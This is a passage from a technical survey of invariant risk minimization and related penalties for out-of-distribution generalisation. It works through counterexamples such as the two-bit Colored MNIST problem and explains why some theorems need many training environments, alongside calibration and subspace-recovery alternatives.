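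*Model-Based Domain Generalization* (Robey, Pappas and Hassani, 2021) applied the adaptive update to a constraint much like RICE's. It trained a network to translate images between environments, for example by turning a red 5 green, and limited the average change this caused in the classifier's output to 0.025. On Colored MNIST's reversed-colour environment, accuracy was 27.2% with a fixed weight and 63.5% with an adaptive one. The fixed-weight runs never brought the output change down to the limit, so a larger fixed weight might have closed part of the gap. The theory behind the method also does not cover Colored MNIST, where colour depends on the label, because it assumes that the label does not influence the parts of the input that vary between environments.

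The 2025 total-variation method of Wang and colleagues also learns λ, but without a stated tolerance. A small network computes λ from the parameters of Φ. Training alternates between changing Φ to lower the penalised loss and changing the small network to increase λ times the penalty. The penalty is never negative, so the second step pushes λ up whenever the penalty is positive. The objective sets no upper limit on λ, so its final value depends on the limits of the small network and the length of training.

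In Wang and colleagues' experiments, learning λ for the original IRM penalty raised average accuracy from 86.7% to 89.0% on simulated data and from 64.7% to 67.1% at identifying land cover from satellite data. It also reduced the mean squared error in predicting house prices from 0.46 to 0.35. The method still needed a warm-up, since on the simulated data the learned λ was introduced only after 2,000 epochs.

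Wang and colleagues also prove that their algorithm converges, but the proof gives little information about where. In the proof, the kth step has length 1/k^p, with p greater than 1. The total length of the steps is therefore finite, so the parameters must converge even if they are far from a solution. With p = 2, for instance, neither Φ nor the small network can move more than 1.65 from its starting point.

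Chen and colleagues treat the training loss, the IRMv1 penalty and the V-REx penalty as three separate objectives. They look for a Pareto optimal model, meaning that no other model is at least as good on all three objectives and better on at least one. After a warm-up on the training loss alone, their algorithm, PAIR, recomputes the three weights at every step from the current gradients. It can reach models on non-convex parts of the Pareto front, which minimising a fixed weighted sum cannot. The user must still choose how much each objective matters, and they mostly used relative preferences of 1, 10¹⁰ and 10¹² for the loss, the IRMv1 penalty and the V-REx penalty.

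On the original Colored MNIST, PAIR reached 69.2 ± 0.7% test accuracy, while the same three objectives with fixed weights reached 65.8 ± 2.9%. On the modified version, they reached 83.7 ± 1.2% and 81.6 ± 2.0%. But V-REx alone, with a fixed weight, reached 68.6 ± 0.7% and 82.9 ± 1.3% on the two versions, so most of PAIR's advantage over IRMv1 may come from adding the V-REx penalty.

Chen and colleagues added that penalty because no choice of weights would have been enough without it. In the case they studied, another predictor has the same zero IRMv1 penalty as the invariant predictor and a lower training loss. A method that uses only those two quantities therefore has no basis for preferring the invariant predictor, whatever the value of λ.

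Adapting λ can do harm if the constraint is wrong for the problem. In the linear example, equal risks require a predictor that uses X2 alone, so an algorithm that raised λ until the V-REx penalty vanished would reduce the weight on X1 to zero. A model can also satisfy a constraint on the training data but violate it on new data. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that a fixed penalty has the same problem.

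### Is this regularised ERM?

Statisticians call adding a weighted term to the average loss regularisation, and Arjovsky and colleagues call λ a regulariser. The name fits the calculation, but regularisation classically has a different purpose. Ridge regression, for example, adds λ times the sum of the squared weights, which limits how complex the fitted model can be and so keeps a flexible model from fitting the noise in a small sample. As the sample grows, the noise averages out and the penalty can shrink.

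The IRMv1 penalty weight λ should not shrink as data accumulates. The linear example uses exact expectations, as if data were unlimited, and ERM still puts almost all its weight on X2, so shrinking λ would bring back that solution. The same is true of RICE, whose weight on X2 in the example is 10/(11 + λ) regardless of sample size.

The IRMv1 penalty also does not favour simple models. The squared weights of the ERM predictor add up to 0.88 and those of the invariant predictor to 1, so ridge regression would favour the ERM predictor. Arjovsky and colleagues give a more extreme example in the imaginary dialogue at the end of their paper, where predicting Y from its causes takes weights of about a million and predicting it from its effects takes weights of a millionth or less. With too few examples to tell the two predictors apart, any preference for small weights leads to the spurious solution.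 RICE is closer to a classical regulariser in this respect, because requiring the same output for many inputs shrinks the set of available models.

Calling these penalties regularisers is partly justified, because with a finite λ the methods trade invariance against training loss, as a regulariser trades simplicity against it. A speaker in the dialogue suggests using cross-validation to weaken the IRM penalty when a model has too little capacity, and falling back on ERM. That makes sense if invariance is a preference, the case in which Ramirez and colleagues also consider penalties appropriate. If invariance is a requirement, the name encourages people to mistakenly choose λ as they usually choose a regulariser's weight, by accuracy on held-out data from the training sources, where the spurious feature still helps. "Penalised ERM" describes the same calculation without suggesting this way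 of choosing λ.

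## Predictors that pass the test without being invariant

Increasing λ does not help if the condition that the penalty enforces selects the wrong predictor. For IRMv1 that condition is scalar IRM, which requires only that multiplying all the predictions by a common factor brings no gain. Kamath and colleagues found a simple problem in which scalar IRM selects a predictor that uses a spurious feature.

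### The two-bit problem

The problem is the two-bit version of Colored MNIST, modified so that shape predicts the label more reliably. The label Y is −1 or +1 with equal probability. The shape bit X1 differs from Y in 10% of examples. The colour bit X2 independently differs from Y in a fraction β of examples, where β is 0.2 in one training environment, 0.25 in the other and 0.9 in the test environment. Shape is therefore a better guide to the training labels than colour, the reverse of the original task.

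The problem looks the same if we flip the signs of all three variables, and the best predictors share this symmetry. Two numbers then describe a predictor completely:

- p is its output when both bits are +1.
- q is its output when the shape is +1 and the colour is −1.

Flipping both bits flips the sign of the output. A predictor that ignores colour has p = q.

When both bits are +1, the average label is 0.946 in the first training environment and 0.929 in the second. When the shape is +1 and the colour is −1, the averages are 0.385 and 0.5. Given only that the shape is +1, the average is 0.8 in every environment. The only invariant predictors are therefore the one with p = q = 0.8 and the constant zero.

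### Four solutions to the scalar condition

Under squared loss, the scalar condition is

E_e[(Φ(X) − Y)Φ(X)] = 0 in every training environment e.

The bits agree with probability 0.9 − 0.8β and differ with probability 0.1 + 0.8β. Writing out the expectation gives

(0.9 − 0.8β)p² − (0.9 − β)p + (0.1 + 0.8β)q² − (β − 0.1)q = 0.

The left-hand side is a straight-line function of β. For it to be zero at both 0.2 and 0.25, its slope must be zero, which means

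(p − q)(1 − 0.8(p + q)) = 0.

So either p = q or p + q = 1.25. The part without β must also be zero. If p = q, that part reduces to p² − 0.8p = 0, whose solutions, 0 and 0.8, give the two invariant predictors. If p + q = 1.25, it reduces to p² − 1.25p + 0.28125 = 0, whose solutions, 0.956 and 0.294, give two more predictors that both use colour.

The table compares the four solutions with ERM. The loss is half the squared error.

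| Predictor | p | q | Loss, β = 0.2 | Loss, β = 0.25 | Loss, β = 0.9 (test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.938 | 0.446 | 0.150 | 0.161 | 0.304 |
| Shape only (selected by IRM) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.180 | 0.180 | 0.180 |
| First colour solution (selected by scalar IRM) | 0.956 | 0.294 | 0.151 | 0.167 | 0.382 |
| Second colour solution | 0.294 | 0.956 | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.118 |
| Constant zero | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

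(Kamath and colleagues print 0.28 for ERM's test loss, but the outputs they list give 0.30. The order of the methods is the same either way.)

The first colour solution has the lowest training loss of the four, so scalar IRM selects it. This solution depends more on colour than the ERM predictor does and has a higher test loss. Full IRM has a slightly higher training loss but the lowest test loss of the three methods.

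Every predictor in the table except the constant zero has the same sign as the shape bit, so each is 90% accurate in every environment. They go wrong in their confidence, which affects the loss but not the accuracy.

### Errors that cancel

The first colour solution's output is too high when the bits agree and too low when they differ. In the first training environment, it outputs 0.956 where the average label is 0.946, and 0.294 where the average label is 0.385. Scalar IRM multiplies each error by the output and by how often the case occurs, then adds the results. The two products are +0.0069 and −0.0069 in the first environment and +0.018 and −0.018 in the second, so they cancel in both.

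A classifier that could change the two outputs separately would correct both errors, but it would need different corrections in the two environments, which is why full IRM rejects this predictor. A single multiplier moves both outputs in the same direction, so it cannot reduce the risk.

In the linear example, this cancellation cannot happen. All the variables are Gaussian with mean zero, so the average of Y at output h is h multiplied by E_e[ΦY]/E_e[Φ²]. The scalar condition sets that ratio to 1, so the average of Y equals h for every h. Scalar IRM and full IRM therefore agree on this example, so it did not reveal the problem.

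The colour solutions exist only if shape predicts the label reliably enough. Léon Bottou showed Kamath and colleagues that under squared loss these solutions appear when the shape bit is wrong less than 14.6% or more than 85.4% of the time. In the original Colored MNIST the shape bit is wrong 25% of the time, so scalar IRM selects the right predictor. Under logistic loss, the 14.6% threshold falls to about 7.7%.

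Even when the classifier is unrestricted, the choice of loss can let a predictor pass the test without being invariant. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) points out that if the risk counts mistakes, IRM's constraint makes the environments agree only on where the probability of a positive label crosses one half. The two raw bits would then pass the test here, because following the shape is the best rule in both training environments. Squared and logistic loss do not have this problem.

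### Why a larger λ means more colour

At λ = 0, IRMv1 is ERM, which gives shape a weight of 0.692 and colour a weight of 0.246. These weights are half the sum and half the difference of p and q. The derivatives in the two environments are already tiny, at +0.0013 and −0.0013. There are two ways to remove the difference: reducing the weight on colour to zero or reducing the weight on shape to 0.625.

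The second way raises the total training loss much less, from 0.311 to 0.318, whereas dropping colour would raise it to 0.36. As the weight on shape falls, the predictions become too small in magnitude overall, and a larger weight on colour compensates. The weight on colour is about 0.29 at λ = 1,500 and approaches 0.331 as λ goes to infinity. Kamath and colleagues also found this steady increase when they solved IRMv1 numerically. So a larger penalty weight, the usual remedy for a weak constraint, makes the predictor worse on this problem.

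### Why more environments do not help

For any loss, the derivative in the scalar condition is linear in β, so if it is zero at two values of β, it is zero at all of them. Two training environments therefore rule out the same predictors as infinitely many would. The first colour solution meets the condition even in the test environment, where its loss is more than twice that of the shape-only predictor.

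Extra environments can still change which of the four solutions has the lowest training loss. The first colour solution has the lowest loss if the average β is below about 0.29, the shape-only predictor if it is between 0.29 and 0.71, and the second colour solution if it is higher. Adding a hundred environments with β between 0.1 and 0.28 would leave the first colour solution with the lowest loss. Adding one with β = 0.9 instead would raise the average to 0.45, and scalar IRM would select the shape-only predictor. But the training loss, not the penalty, would then be excluding colour, and scalar IRM would select a colour solution again if another set of environments were unbalanced.

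### V-REx on the same problem

V-REx requires equal risks instead. Only the part of the risk that depends on β matters for this, and setting it to zero gives

(p − q)(2 − 0.8(p + q)) = 0.

So the risks are equal if p = q or p + q = 2.5. Along the first line, the risk is ½(1 − 1.6p + p²), which has a minimum of 0.18 at p = q = 0.8. Along the second line, the lowest risk is 0.28, at p = q = 1.25. The solution is therefore the shape-only predictor with the right confidence. Finite penalties also reduce the weight on colour, from 0.246 under ERM to about 0.05 at λ = 10,000.

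On the linear example, the outcome was reversed, and scalar IRM selected X1 while V-REx selected the spurious X2. V-REx's requirement of equal risks works in the two-bit problem because the shape is equally reliable in every environment, unlike X1 in the linear example.

V-REx would also fail on a slightly modified two-bit problem. Suppose some images are smudged, and the shape is wrong in 30% of these but in only 10% of the clear ones. Even a predictor that allows for the smudging has a loss of 0.42 on smudged images and 0.18 on clear ones. If one environment has a larger share of smudged images than the other, the predictor's risk differs between them, although the relation between shape, smudging and label is the same in both. *Weighted Risk Invariance* (2024) demonstrates such a case: some inputs are noisier than others, their proportions shift, and training with the V-REx penalty does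 not produce the invariant classifier.

### The experiment with neural networks

The calculations so far assume unlimited data and an exact minimiser. Kamath and colleagues also trained networks on coloured digit images with the same error rates. They ran each method 100 times with settings drawn at random from the ranges used in the original IRM experiment.

On the original Colored MNIST, IRMv1 had a clearly lower test loss than ERM. On the new version, the two methods did about equally badly. The networks with the lowest training objectives had a test loss of around 0.5, no better than always predicting zero. The exact solutions have losses of 0.30 for ERM and 0.38 for IRMv1, so both methods did worse than expected, and ERM didn't show the expected advantage. The two-bit calculation doesn't account for the networks having to learn to recognise digits from a finite sample.

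The predicted failure was easier to see when Kamath and colleagues had the network process the greyscale image and the colour separately. It was clearest when they also swapped the roles of the two features, so that colour was the reliable one. A network reads colour almost perfectly, so the swapped version is closer to the two-bit problem. The failure was generally less visible with logistic loss. The experiments therefore support the claim that IRMv1 can lose its advantage over ERM in practice, but only partly support the stronger claim that it does worse than ERM.

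### Calibration in every environment

One way to stop the errors from cancelling is to require the model to be calibrated in each training environment separately, as Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021) propose in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*. A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities are correct, so that 90% of the patients it gives a 90% chance of illness are ill. If the true rate among those patients is 85% in one hospital and 95% in another, the model probably relies on something that differs between the hospitals.

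For two-class problems, this condition is nearly the same as full IRM. Wald and colleagues prove that a model calibrated in every environment is invariant. Conversely, suitably relabelling the outputs of any invariant model makes it calibrated in every environment without increasing its squared error. In the two-bit problem, the condition rules out both colour solutions, leaving only the shape-only predictor and the constant zero.

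A small extension of the classifier would be enough for that problem. If w could both rescale the output and add a multiple of its cube, the two errors would have to cancel under two different weightings, which is possible only if both are zero. A network's outputs take many more values, so a network needs a condition that covers all of them.

Wald and colleagues' penalty, called CLOvE, is designed to do this. For each example i, it takes the model's confidence r_i, the probability it gives to its preferred class, and compares this with c_i, which is 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 if not. The penalty in one environment with n examples is

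(1/n²) Σ_i Σ_j (c_i − r_i)(c_j − r_j) k(r_i, r_j),

where k is close to 1 for similar confidences and shrinks as they move apart. Two overconfident examples with similar confidence add to the penalty. An overconfident and an underconfident example offset each other fully only if their confidences are equal. Training adds the penalties for all the environments to the ordinary loss, with a weight λ.

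On a version of Colored MNIST in which colour was the reliable feature, most CLOvE models came close to the best invariant predictor's test loss. The IRMv1 models were more scattered, and the one with the lowest objective was close to the wrong solution that the two-bit theory predicts. When the digit was the reliable feature, errors in classifying digits made it hard for CLOvE to find the invariant predictor. On the original task, more IRMv1 models than CLOvE models were close to invariant, although Wald and colleagues had not tuned the search ranges for CLOvE.

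Calibration also helped in choosing between trained models. Across 300 models trained on Colored MNIST with ERM, IRMv1 or CLOvE, average calibration error on held-out training environments correlated with test accuracy at −0.92, compared with −0.59 for the IRMv1 penalty. Choosing the model with the highest held-out accuracy gave 11% accuracy on the test environment, while choosing the best-calibrated model above a minimum accuracy gave 65%. The second method worked only if the minimum was below 75%, the most that a predictor based on shape can reach, and someone with a new dataset would not know where to set it.

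On Camelyon17, a real dataset of tissue images from five hospitals, fine-tuning an ERM model with CLOvE also raised accuracy at an unseen hospital, from 66.7% to 75.8%. Fine-tuning retrained the top layers on validation images that the original model had not learned from, so part of the gain may come from the extra data. Using those images only to rescale the original model's outputs raised accuracy to 71.2%.

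Calibration can still miss several things:

- **Environments that look different.** If a network can tell which environment an image comes from, it can give the best colour-dependent prediction for each one. In the two-bit problem it would output 0.946 and 0.385 in the first environment and 0.929 and 0.5 in the second. Each output is correct in the only environment where it occurs, so the model passes.
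- **Errors in opposite classes.** CLOvE treats a 90% probability of illness and a 90% probability of health as the same confidence. Overconfidence in one class can therefore offset underconfidence in the other, although the definition of calibration does not allow this.
- **A poor choice among invariant predictors.** Kamath and colleagues give an example with two features, each of which yields an invariant predictor. One has a loss of 0.47 everywhere. The other's loss ranges from 0.455 to 0.5, depending on how often its feature is zero. If the training environments are all favourable to the second predictor, full IRM selects it, although in the worst environments it is no better than predicting zero.

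### The reciprocal condition

Huh and Baidya trace the failure of scalar IRM to the way it compares environments. Full IRM requires the average label at each output to equal that output, so the average label must be the same in every environment. Scalar IRM only requires E_e[ΦY] to equal E_e[Φ²], and both can change between environments. For the first colour solution, both are 0.698 in one training environment and 0.665 in the other, so it passes the scalar test even though these values differ between environments.

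Their alternative reverses the roles of prediction and label. Instead of fixing the average label for each prediction, it requires the average prediction for each label, E_e[Φ(X) | Y = y], to be the same in every environment. The practical version requires only that

E_e[Φ(X)Y] is equal in all training environments,

and penalises the squared differences. In the two-bit problem, this quantity is (0.9 − β)p + (β − 0.1)q. It stays constant as β changes only if p = q, so the condition rules out both colour solutions and leaves the shape-only predictor as the best choice. For a linear model the constraint is also linear, so the penalty has no false minima like those of IRMv1.

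In Huh and Baidya's image experiments, training with the reciprocal penalty gave a test risk of 0.46 on the shape-and-texture regression task, the same as ERM on data without the spurious link. IRMv1 gave 0.62, even with the augmented Lagrangian. On the second version of Colored MNIST, the risk was 0.29 with the reciprocal penalty and 0.47 with IRMv1, but the accuracies were nearly equal, at 90% and 91%. As in the two-bit table, a model can classify every image by shape while colour still distorts its confidence, which affects the risk but not the accuracy.

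However, Huh and Baidya rely on a stronger assumption about the data, namely that the label and the invariant features have the same distributions in every environment. The linear example violates this assumption. The practical version requires E_e[ΦY] to be equal across environments. For weights a on X1 and b on X2, E_e[ΦY] is s(a + 2b), which is equal at s = 10 and s = 20 only if a = −2b. The lowest-risk predictor under this constraint is the constant zero, so the practical version excludes the correct predictor. The full version requires the average of Φ given Y to be equal across environments. Given Y = y, the average of X1 is y/2 and the average of X2 is y in both environments, so every linear predictor meets this requirement, including the one that ERM selects.

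## How many environments the guarantees need

IRM's constraint compares only the training environments. Even with unlimited data, an exact solution of the full constrained problem may use a feature whose relation to the label is the same in all of those environments but different elsewhere. More environments make such coincidences less likely. The number needed depends on the assumptions about the data, and the theorems below require anywhere from two environments to about twice as many as there are inputs.

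### Linear general position

Arjovsky and colleagues proved the original guarantee for linear models. They assume that Y is a linear function of some causal variables plus noise ε that is independent of them. The inputs are a linear mixture of the causal variables and other variables, and some linear map recovers the causal ones. The noise may be correlated with the other variables, so ERM may use them to predict Y.

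Suppose there are d inputs and Φ has rank r, meaning that it passes on r independent combinations of them. The training environments are in linear general position of degree r if there are more than d − r + d/r of them and, for every non-zero vector u, the vectors

E_e[XXᵀ]u − E_e[Xε]

together span more than d − r dimensions. The theorem states that a predictor built on such a Φ is then invariant across the training environments exactly when it is invariant across all environments.

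To prove this, let u be the difference between the model's weights on the inputs and the correct weights. If w is optimal on Φ in environment e, the normal equations require Φ to map the vector above to zero. The vectors that Φ maps to zero form a space of only d − r dimensions, so they cannot include the vectors from every training environment unless u = 0.

The span condition excludes environments that repeat one another, such as two random halves of one dataset. Arjovsky and colleagues show that it fails only for a negligible (measure-zero) set of input covariances. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the small linear example, d = 2 and r = 1, so the theorem requires at least four environments, but two were enough. The span condition also fails there, however many values of s we add, because the vectors for any predictor aX1 all point in the same direction. In the enlarged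 version, with 20 inputs and 10 causes, the theorem requires at least 13 environments, but IRMv1 did well with three.

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) points out that the theorem also has a gap. It describes a Φ of a given rank, but nothing connects that rank to the solution of IRM's objective, which rewards only low training risk. The theorem therefore motivates the objective but does not guarantee what minimising it will produce. It also does not cover cases with fewer environments than it requires.

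The required number of environments also grows with the number of inputs. A Colored MNIST image has 392 inputs (14 × 14 pixels in two colour channels), so a linear Φ that kept half of that information would need at least 199 environments. Arjovsky and colleagues tried but failed to formulate a similar condition for non-linear models and prove that it usually holds.

### A threshold in a Gaussian model

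Rosenfeld and colleagues replaced the number of inputs with the number of spurious dimensions. In their model, the label y is −1 or +1, and two sets of features depend on it:

- The invariant features z_c are Gaussian with mean yμ_c and variance σ_c² in each dimension.
- The spurious features z_s are Gaussian with mean yμ_e and variance σ_e² in each dimension.

Only μ_e and σ_e change between environments. The model receives a scrambled version of all the features, and the goal is to recover the best predictor that uses only z_c. When the scrambling and Φ are both linear, recovering this predictor depends on whether the number of training environments, m, exceeds the number of spurious dimensions, d_s.

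IRM recovers the best invariant predictor only when the number of environments, m, is greater than the number of spurious dimensions, d_s. If m is greater than d_s and the environments are non-degenerate in a sense similar to the one above, every feasible Φ with a non-zero classifier ignores the spurious features. If m is at most d_s and the means μ_e are linearly independent, some feasible Φ passes d_s + 1 − m combinations of spurious features to the classifier. The resulting predictor has a strictly lower training risk than the best invariant predictor, so the IRM objective favours it.

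Colour in Colored MNIST is a single bit, which may be why two environments can be enough there. For photographs, nobody knows how many independent ways the background, lighting and camera can vary with the label.

### A case with two spurious dimensions

Two spurious features, z1 and z2, can have unit noise and a mean for y = +1 of (1, 0) in one training environment and (0, 1) in the other. Each feature alone is then useful in only one of the two environments, so IRM would reject either one.

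The direction p = (1, 1)/√2 combines z1 and z2 into one feature, p·z, which has mean 1/√2 for y = +1 and unit variance in both environments. When the classes are equally common, the log-odds of the label given this feature are twice that mean times the feature's value. The best coefficient on p·z is therefore √2 in both environments, so p satisfies the constraint. The resulting predictor has log-odds z1 + z2.

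In a new environment with mean (−1, −1), p·z has mean −√2 for y = +1, so on average it has the opposite sign to the label. The best coefficient there would be −2√2.

To see what IRM selects, add one invariant feature z_c with mean 0.5 for y = +1 and unit noise.

| Log-odds of the predictor | Accuracy, both training environments | Accuracy, mean (−1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| z_c (invariant) | 69% | 69% |
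| z1 + z2 (spurious only) | 76% | 8% |
| z_c + z1 + z2 (selected by IRM) | 81% | 19% |

The last predictor is also the ERM solution among linear models. Swapping z1 and z2 swaps the two environments, so ERM gives the two features equal weight, and the best equal weight is the one in the table. The ERM solution already satisfies the constraint, so imposing it does not change the solution for any λ.

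Here the predicted probabilities are exactly right in both training environments, whereas in the two-bit problem errors cancelled in an average. A more flexible classifier w could not improve the predictions, the risks are equal, and the predictor is calibrated in each environment. IRM, V-REx and the calibration penalty therefore all accept it. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend their results to V-REx and several other alternatives to IRM.

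The negative weights that led to V-REx don't help either. The features z_c and p·z each have the same joint distribution with the label in both environments, so that distribution stays the same in every weighted combination of the two, even when one weight is negative.

A third environment helps if it breaks the pattern. The two training means lie on the line z1 + z2 = 1, and p is perpendicular to that line. A third mean on the line, such as (2, −1), would leave p·z feasible. A mean off the line, such as (−1, −1), would rule it out. The same picture explains the threshold in general: d_s points always fit on a flat surface of one dimension fewer than the space, while one more point usually doesn't. (If the noise differs between environments, the points are the means divided by the noise variances.)

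The threshold assumes the method enforces the constraint exactly. With a third mean at (0.9, 0.2), just off the line, the best coefficient on p·z would be 1.56 in that environment and 1.41 in the other two. Exact IRM would reject the feature, but with a finite penalty weight, the difference would add very little to the objective.

### Spurious features that beat the invariant ones

The table also illustrates another theorem by Rosenfeld and colleagues. When m is at most d_s, a predictor that uses only spurious features can be feasible and still make fewer training errors than the best invariant predictor. It makes fewer errors in any environment where the combined spurious feature has a higher ratio of mean to noise than the invariant features, if the classes are not too unbalanced. In the example, the ratio is 0.71 for the spurious feature and 0.5 for the invariant features.

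Extra environments weaken the spurious predictor before they rule it out. If m training environments have perpendicular means of length 1 and unit noise, the best feasible combination has a ratio of 1/√m, so with four environments and at least four spurious dimensions it would only match the invariant feature in the example. In Rosenfeld and colleagues' simulations, the spurious predictor usually kept its advantage until the number of environments approached the number of spurious dimensions minus the number of invariant ones.

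They also trained models on data with three invariant and six spurious dimensions. A model could reach 71.9% accuracy using only the invariant features, and 99.8% using all the features on environments like the training ones. They tested each model on environments with the spurious means reversed. With up to six training environments, IRM did about as badly as ERM. With seven or more, it came close to the best invariant predictor.

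In a few runs, six environments were enough for IRM to work. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that the wrong solution is then a single point, which the optimiser can miss. Even with six environments, training was unstable and often collapsed to the ERM solution until they carefully tuned λ and the learning rate.

### When two environments determine the rest

Kamath and colleagues ask when invariance across the training environments carries over to a whole family of environments described by a parameter θ. It is not enough that the environments change continuously with θ. They show this with a path through the two-bit environments:

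- As θ rises from 0 to ¼, the shape bit is wrong 10% of the time, and the error rate of the colour bit rises from 0 to 30%.
- As θ rises from ¼ to 1, the colour bit stays at 30%, and the error rate of the shape bit rises from 10% to 100%.

Suppose the training data include all of the infinitely many environments with θ below ¼. The shape-only predictor is invariant across them, with a loss of 0.18. Beyond ¼ the shape becomes unreliable, which no amount of data from below ¼ can reveal. The predictor's loss then rises towards 1.62, more than three times that of always predicting zero.

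Kamath and colleagues exclude such turns by requiring the probabilities to be analytic functions of θ. An analytic function equals a power series around each point, so its values on any small interval determine it everywhere. If the inputs and labels also take only finitely many values, almost any two distinct environments are enough for full IRM, meaning every predictor invariant across the pair is invariant across the whole family. For scalar IRM, their general proof requires a continuous range of training environments, although two were enough to determine the set of solutions in the two-bit problem.

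This result doesn't conflict with the Gaussian threshold because the settings differ. With finitely many inputs, Φ can group them in only finitely many ways. If a group's average label changes with θ, it is the same in both environments only for exceptional pairs of environments, and combining the exceptions from finitely many groupings still gives an exceptional set. With continuous features, Φ can use any of infinitely many directions, and one of them may happen to suit the particular training environments, as p did. For full IRM with infinitely many possible inputs, Kamath and colleagues' proof also requires a continuous range of environments.

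### Two invariant predictors

IRM can select the wrong invariant predictor even when the training environments are enough to identify all of them. This happens in an example from Kamath and colleagues with two invariant predictors, one whose loss is steady across environments and one whose loss varies.

The features X1 and X2 each take the values −1, 0 and 1. In every environment, the average label is 0.3X1 given X1 alone and 0.3X2 given X2 alone. The relation between the label and both features together changes across environments, so no invariant predictor can combine them. X1 is zero with probability 1/3, and X2 is zero with probability 1/3 + 2θ, where θ varies between −1/6 and 1/3.

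A feature that equals zero gives no information about the label, so the loss of the predictor 0.3X2 is 0.47 + 0.09θ, while the loss of 0.3X1 is constant. IRM therefore selects 0.3X2 if θ is negative in all the training environments, and adding more environments with negative θ would not change the choice.

Requiring the features and the label to have the same joint distribution in every environment would exclude X2. V-REx's requirement of equal risks would also reject 0.3X2. But Kamath and colleagues note that requiring the same joint distribution is too strict for many problems, since no useful predictor can meet this requirement if the label proportions change between environments.

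### Conditions for the lowest OOD risk

In *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Toyota and Fukumizu (2024) give conditions under which every solution of the constrained problem minimises OOD risk. They split the input into X1 and X2 and let E_all contain every distribution with a given conditional distribution of Y given X1, so X2 can relate to X1 and Y in any way. They don't assume linear or Gaussian data, and Φ and w can be any continuous functions. Their definition of invariance is slightly stricter than IRM's because it requires the whole distribution of Y given Φ(X), not only its mean, to match across environments.

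For squared loss, the theorem has four conditions:

1. Every representation that is invariant across the training environments is invariant across all environments.
2. The training environments together cover every value of X1.
3. Φ has at least as many output dimensions as X1.
4. Y given X1 has a continuous probability density.

For classification with logistic loss, the last condition becomes that at least two labels are possible at every value of X1.

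The key step is to show that a representation invariant across all environments can depend only on X1. Suppose that, at some value of X1, changing X2 from a to b changes Φ. Choose a range of labels that has probability strictly between 0 and 1 at that value of X1. In one environment, X2 is a when Y is in the range and b otherwise, and in another it is the reverse. When Φ takes the value produced by a, Y is certainly in the range in the first environment and certainly outside it in the second, so Φ is not invariant.

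An argument like RICE's then shows that no other predictor can have a lower OOD risk than the average of Y given X1. Minimising the training risk finds this average wherever there are data, which is why the proof requires the second condition.

The theorem's conclusion is strong, but its first condition assumes that there are already enough training environments. The condition fails in the case with means (1, 0) and (0, 1), because p·z is invariant across the two training environments but not across all environments. Toyota and Fukumizu say that determining when the condition holds is an unsolved problem for all invariance-based methods. They know of sufficient conditions only for simple linear models, not for their own setting. The theorem also concerns the constrained problem, so it gives no guarantee for IRMv1.

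Kamath and colleagues' example doesn't contradict the theorem because the theorem assumes a large set of environments. Their family of environments varies only θ, which leaves two rival features invariant. Toyota and Fukumizu's set includes environments where any rule based on X2 fails, so no rival stays invariant. But the more ways the environments in E_all can vary, the harder it is for a few training environments to represent them.

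### Recovering the invariant features directly

The threshold of d_s + 1 environments is a limit on IRM's objective, not always on what the data can reveal. Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, use the same Gaussian model but look for the spurious directions before training a classifier. Their first algorithm, ISR-Mean, has four steps:

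1. In each environment, average the inputs of the examples labelled +1.
2. Find the directions in which these averages differ.
3. Project every input onto the directions perpendicular to those.
4. Train a linear classifier on the projected inputs with ERM.

The invariant features have the same class averages in every environment, so any difference in those averages comes from the spurious features. The method has no penalty weight, and neither the search for directions nor the final training can get stuck in a local minimum. But it still needs d_s + 1 environments. If the spurious means in two environments are (1, 0) and (0, 1), they differ only along (1, −1). Removing that direction leaves z_c and p·z, the same features that caused IRM to fail.

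ISR-Cov compares the covariance matrices of the positive examples in two environments. If the spurious noise has a different variance in each environment, the difference between the matrices is non-zero only in the spurious directions and identifies all of them. Two environments are then enough for any number of spurious dimensions.

If the noise variance in the environment with mean (0, 1) is raised from 1 to 2, IRM still accepts a spurious feature, now in the direction (1, 2)/√5, whose best coefficient is 0.89 in both environments. ISR-Cov removes both spurious dimensions using the same data, because it relies on more of the Gaussian model, including the assumption that the noise in the invariant features is the same in every environment. When both environments have equal noise, as in the original case, ISR-Cov cannot identify the spurious dimensions.

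Having more classes can also reduce the number of environments needed. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues, 2023) compares feature averages across environments separately for each class. With m environments, each of k classes can reveal m − 1 spurious directions, so about d_s/k + 1 environments are enough for d_s spurious dimensions if the classes do not repeat the same information. With 20 spurious dimensions and ten classes, that means three environments instead of 21. In Rosenfeld and colleagues' two-class model, the averages for the two classes are negatives of each other, so using both does not reduce the number of environments needed.

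In the 2022 simulations, with five invariant and five spurious dimensions, ISR-Mean matched the best invariant predictor once there were more than five environments. ISR-Cov matched it with two environments when the noise variances differed. On several tasks, IRMv1 needed more environments than ISR-Mean.

Photographs and text don't follow the linear model, so Wang and colleagues applied both algorithms to the features in the last hidden layer of trained networks and replaced only the final classifier. The table gives accuracy in the worst group for networks trained with ERM. The tasks are telling waterbirds from landbirds, recognising hair colour in photographs of celebrities (CelebA), and judging whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another (MultiNLI).

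| Dataset | Original classifier | ISR-Mean | ISR-Cov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 62.9% | 76.1% | 82.5% |
| CelebA | 46.4% | 55.4% | 79.7% |
| MultiNLI | 66.0% | 72.6% | 74.2% |

Each dataset had only two environments, such as land and water backgrounds. The theorem for ISR-Mean would therefore apply only if the network represented the background along a single direction, which nobody has shown. The gains were smaller for networks trained with group DRO, where the changes ranged from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 2.7. Wang and colleagues used worst-group accuracy on validation data to decide when to stop training the networks, which requires knowing the groups.

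Retraining the final layer alone does not explain the improvement. On Waterbirds with CLIP features, worst-group accuracy was 53.0% for an ordinary retrained classifier and 71.8% for ISR-Mean. ISR-Cov reached only 55.8%, so which of the two ISR algorithms works better depends on the features.

### Information-bottleneck penalties

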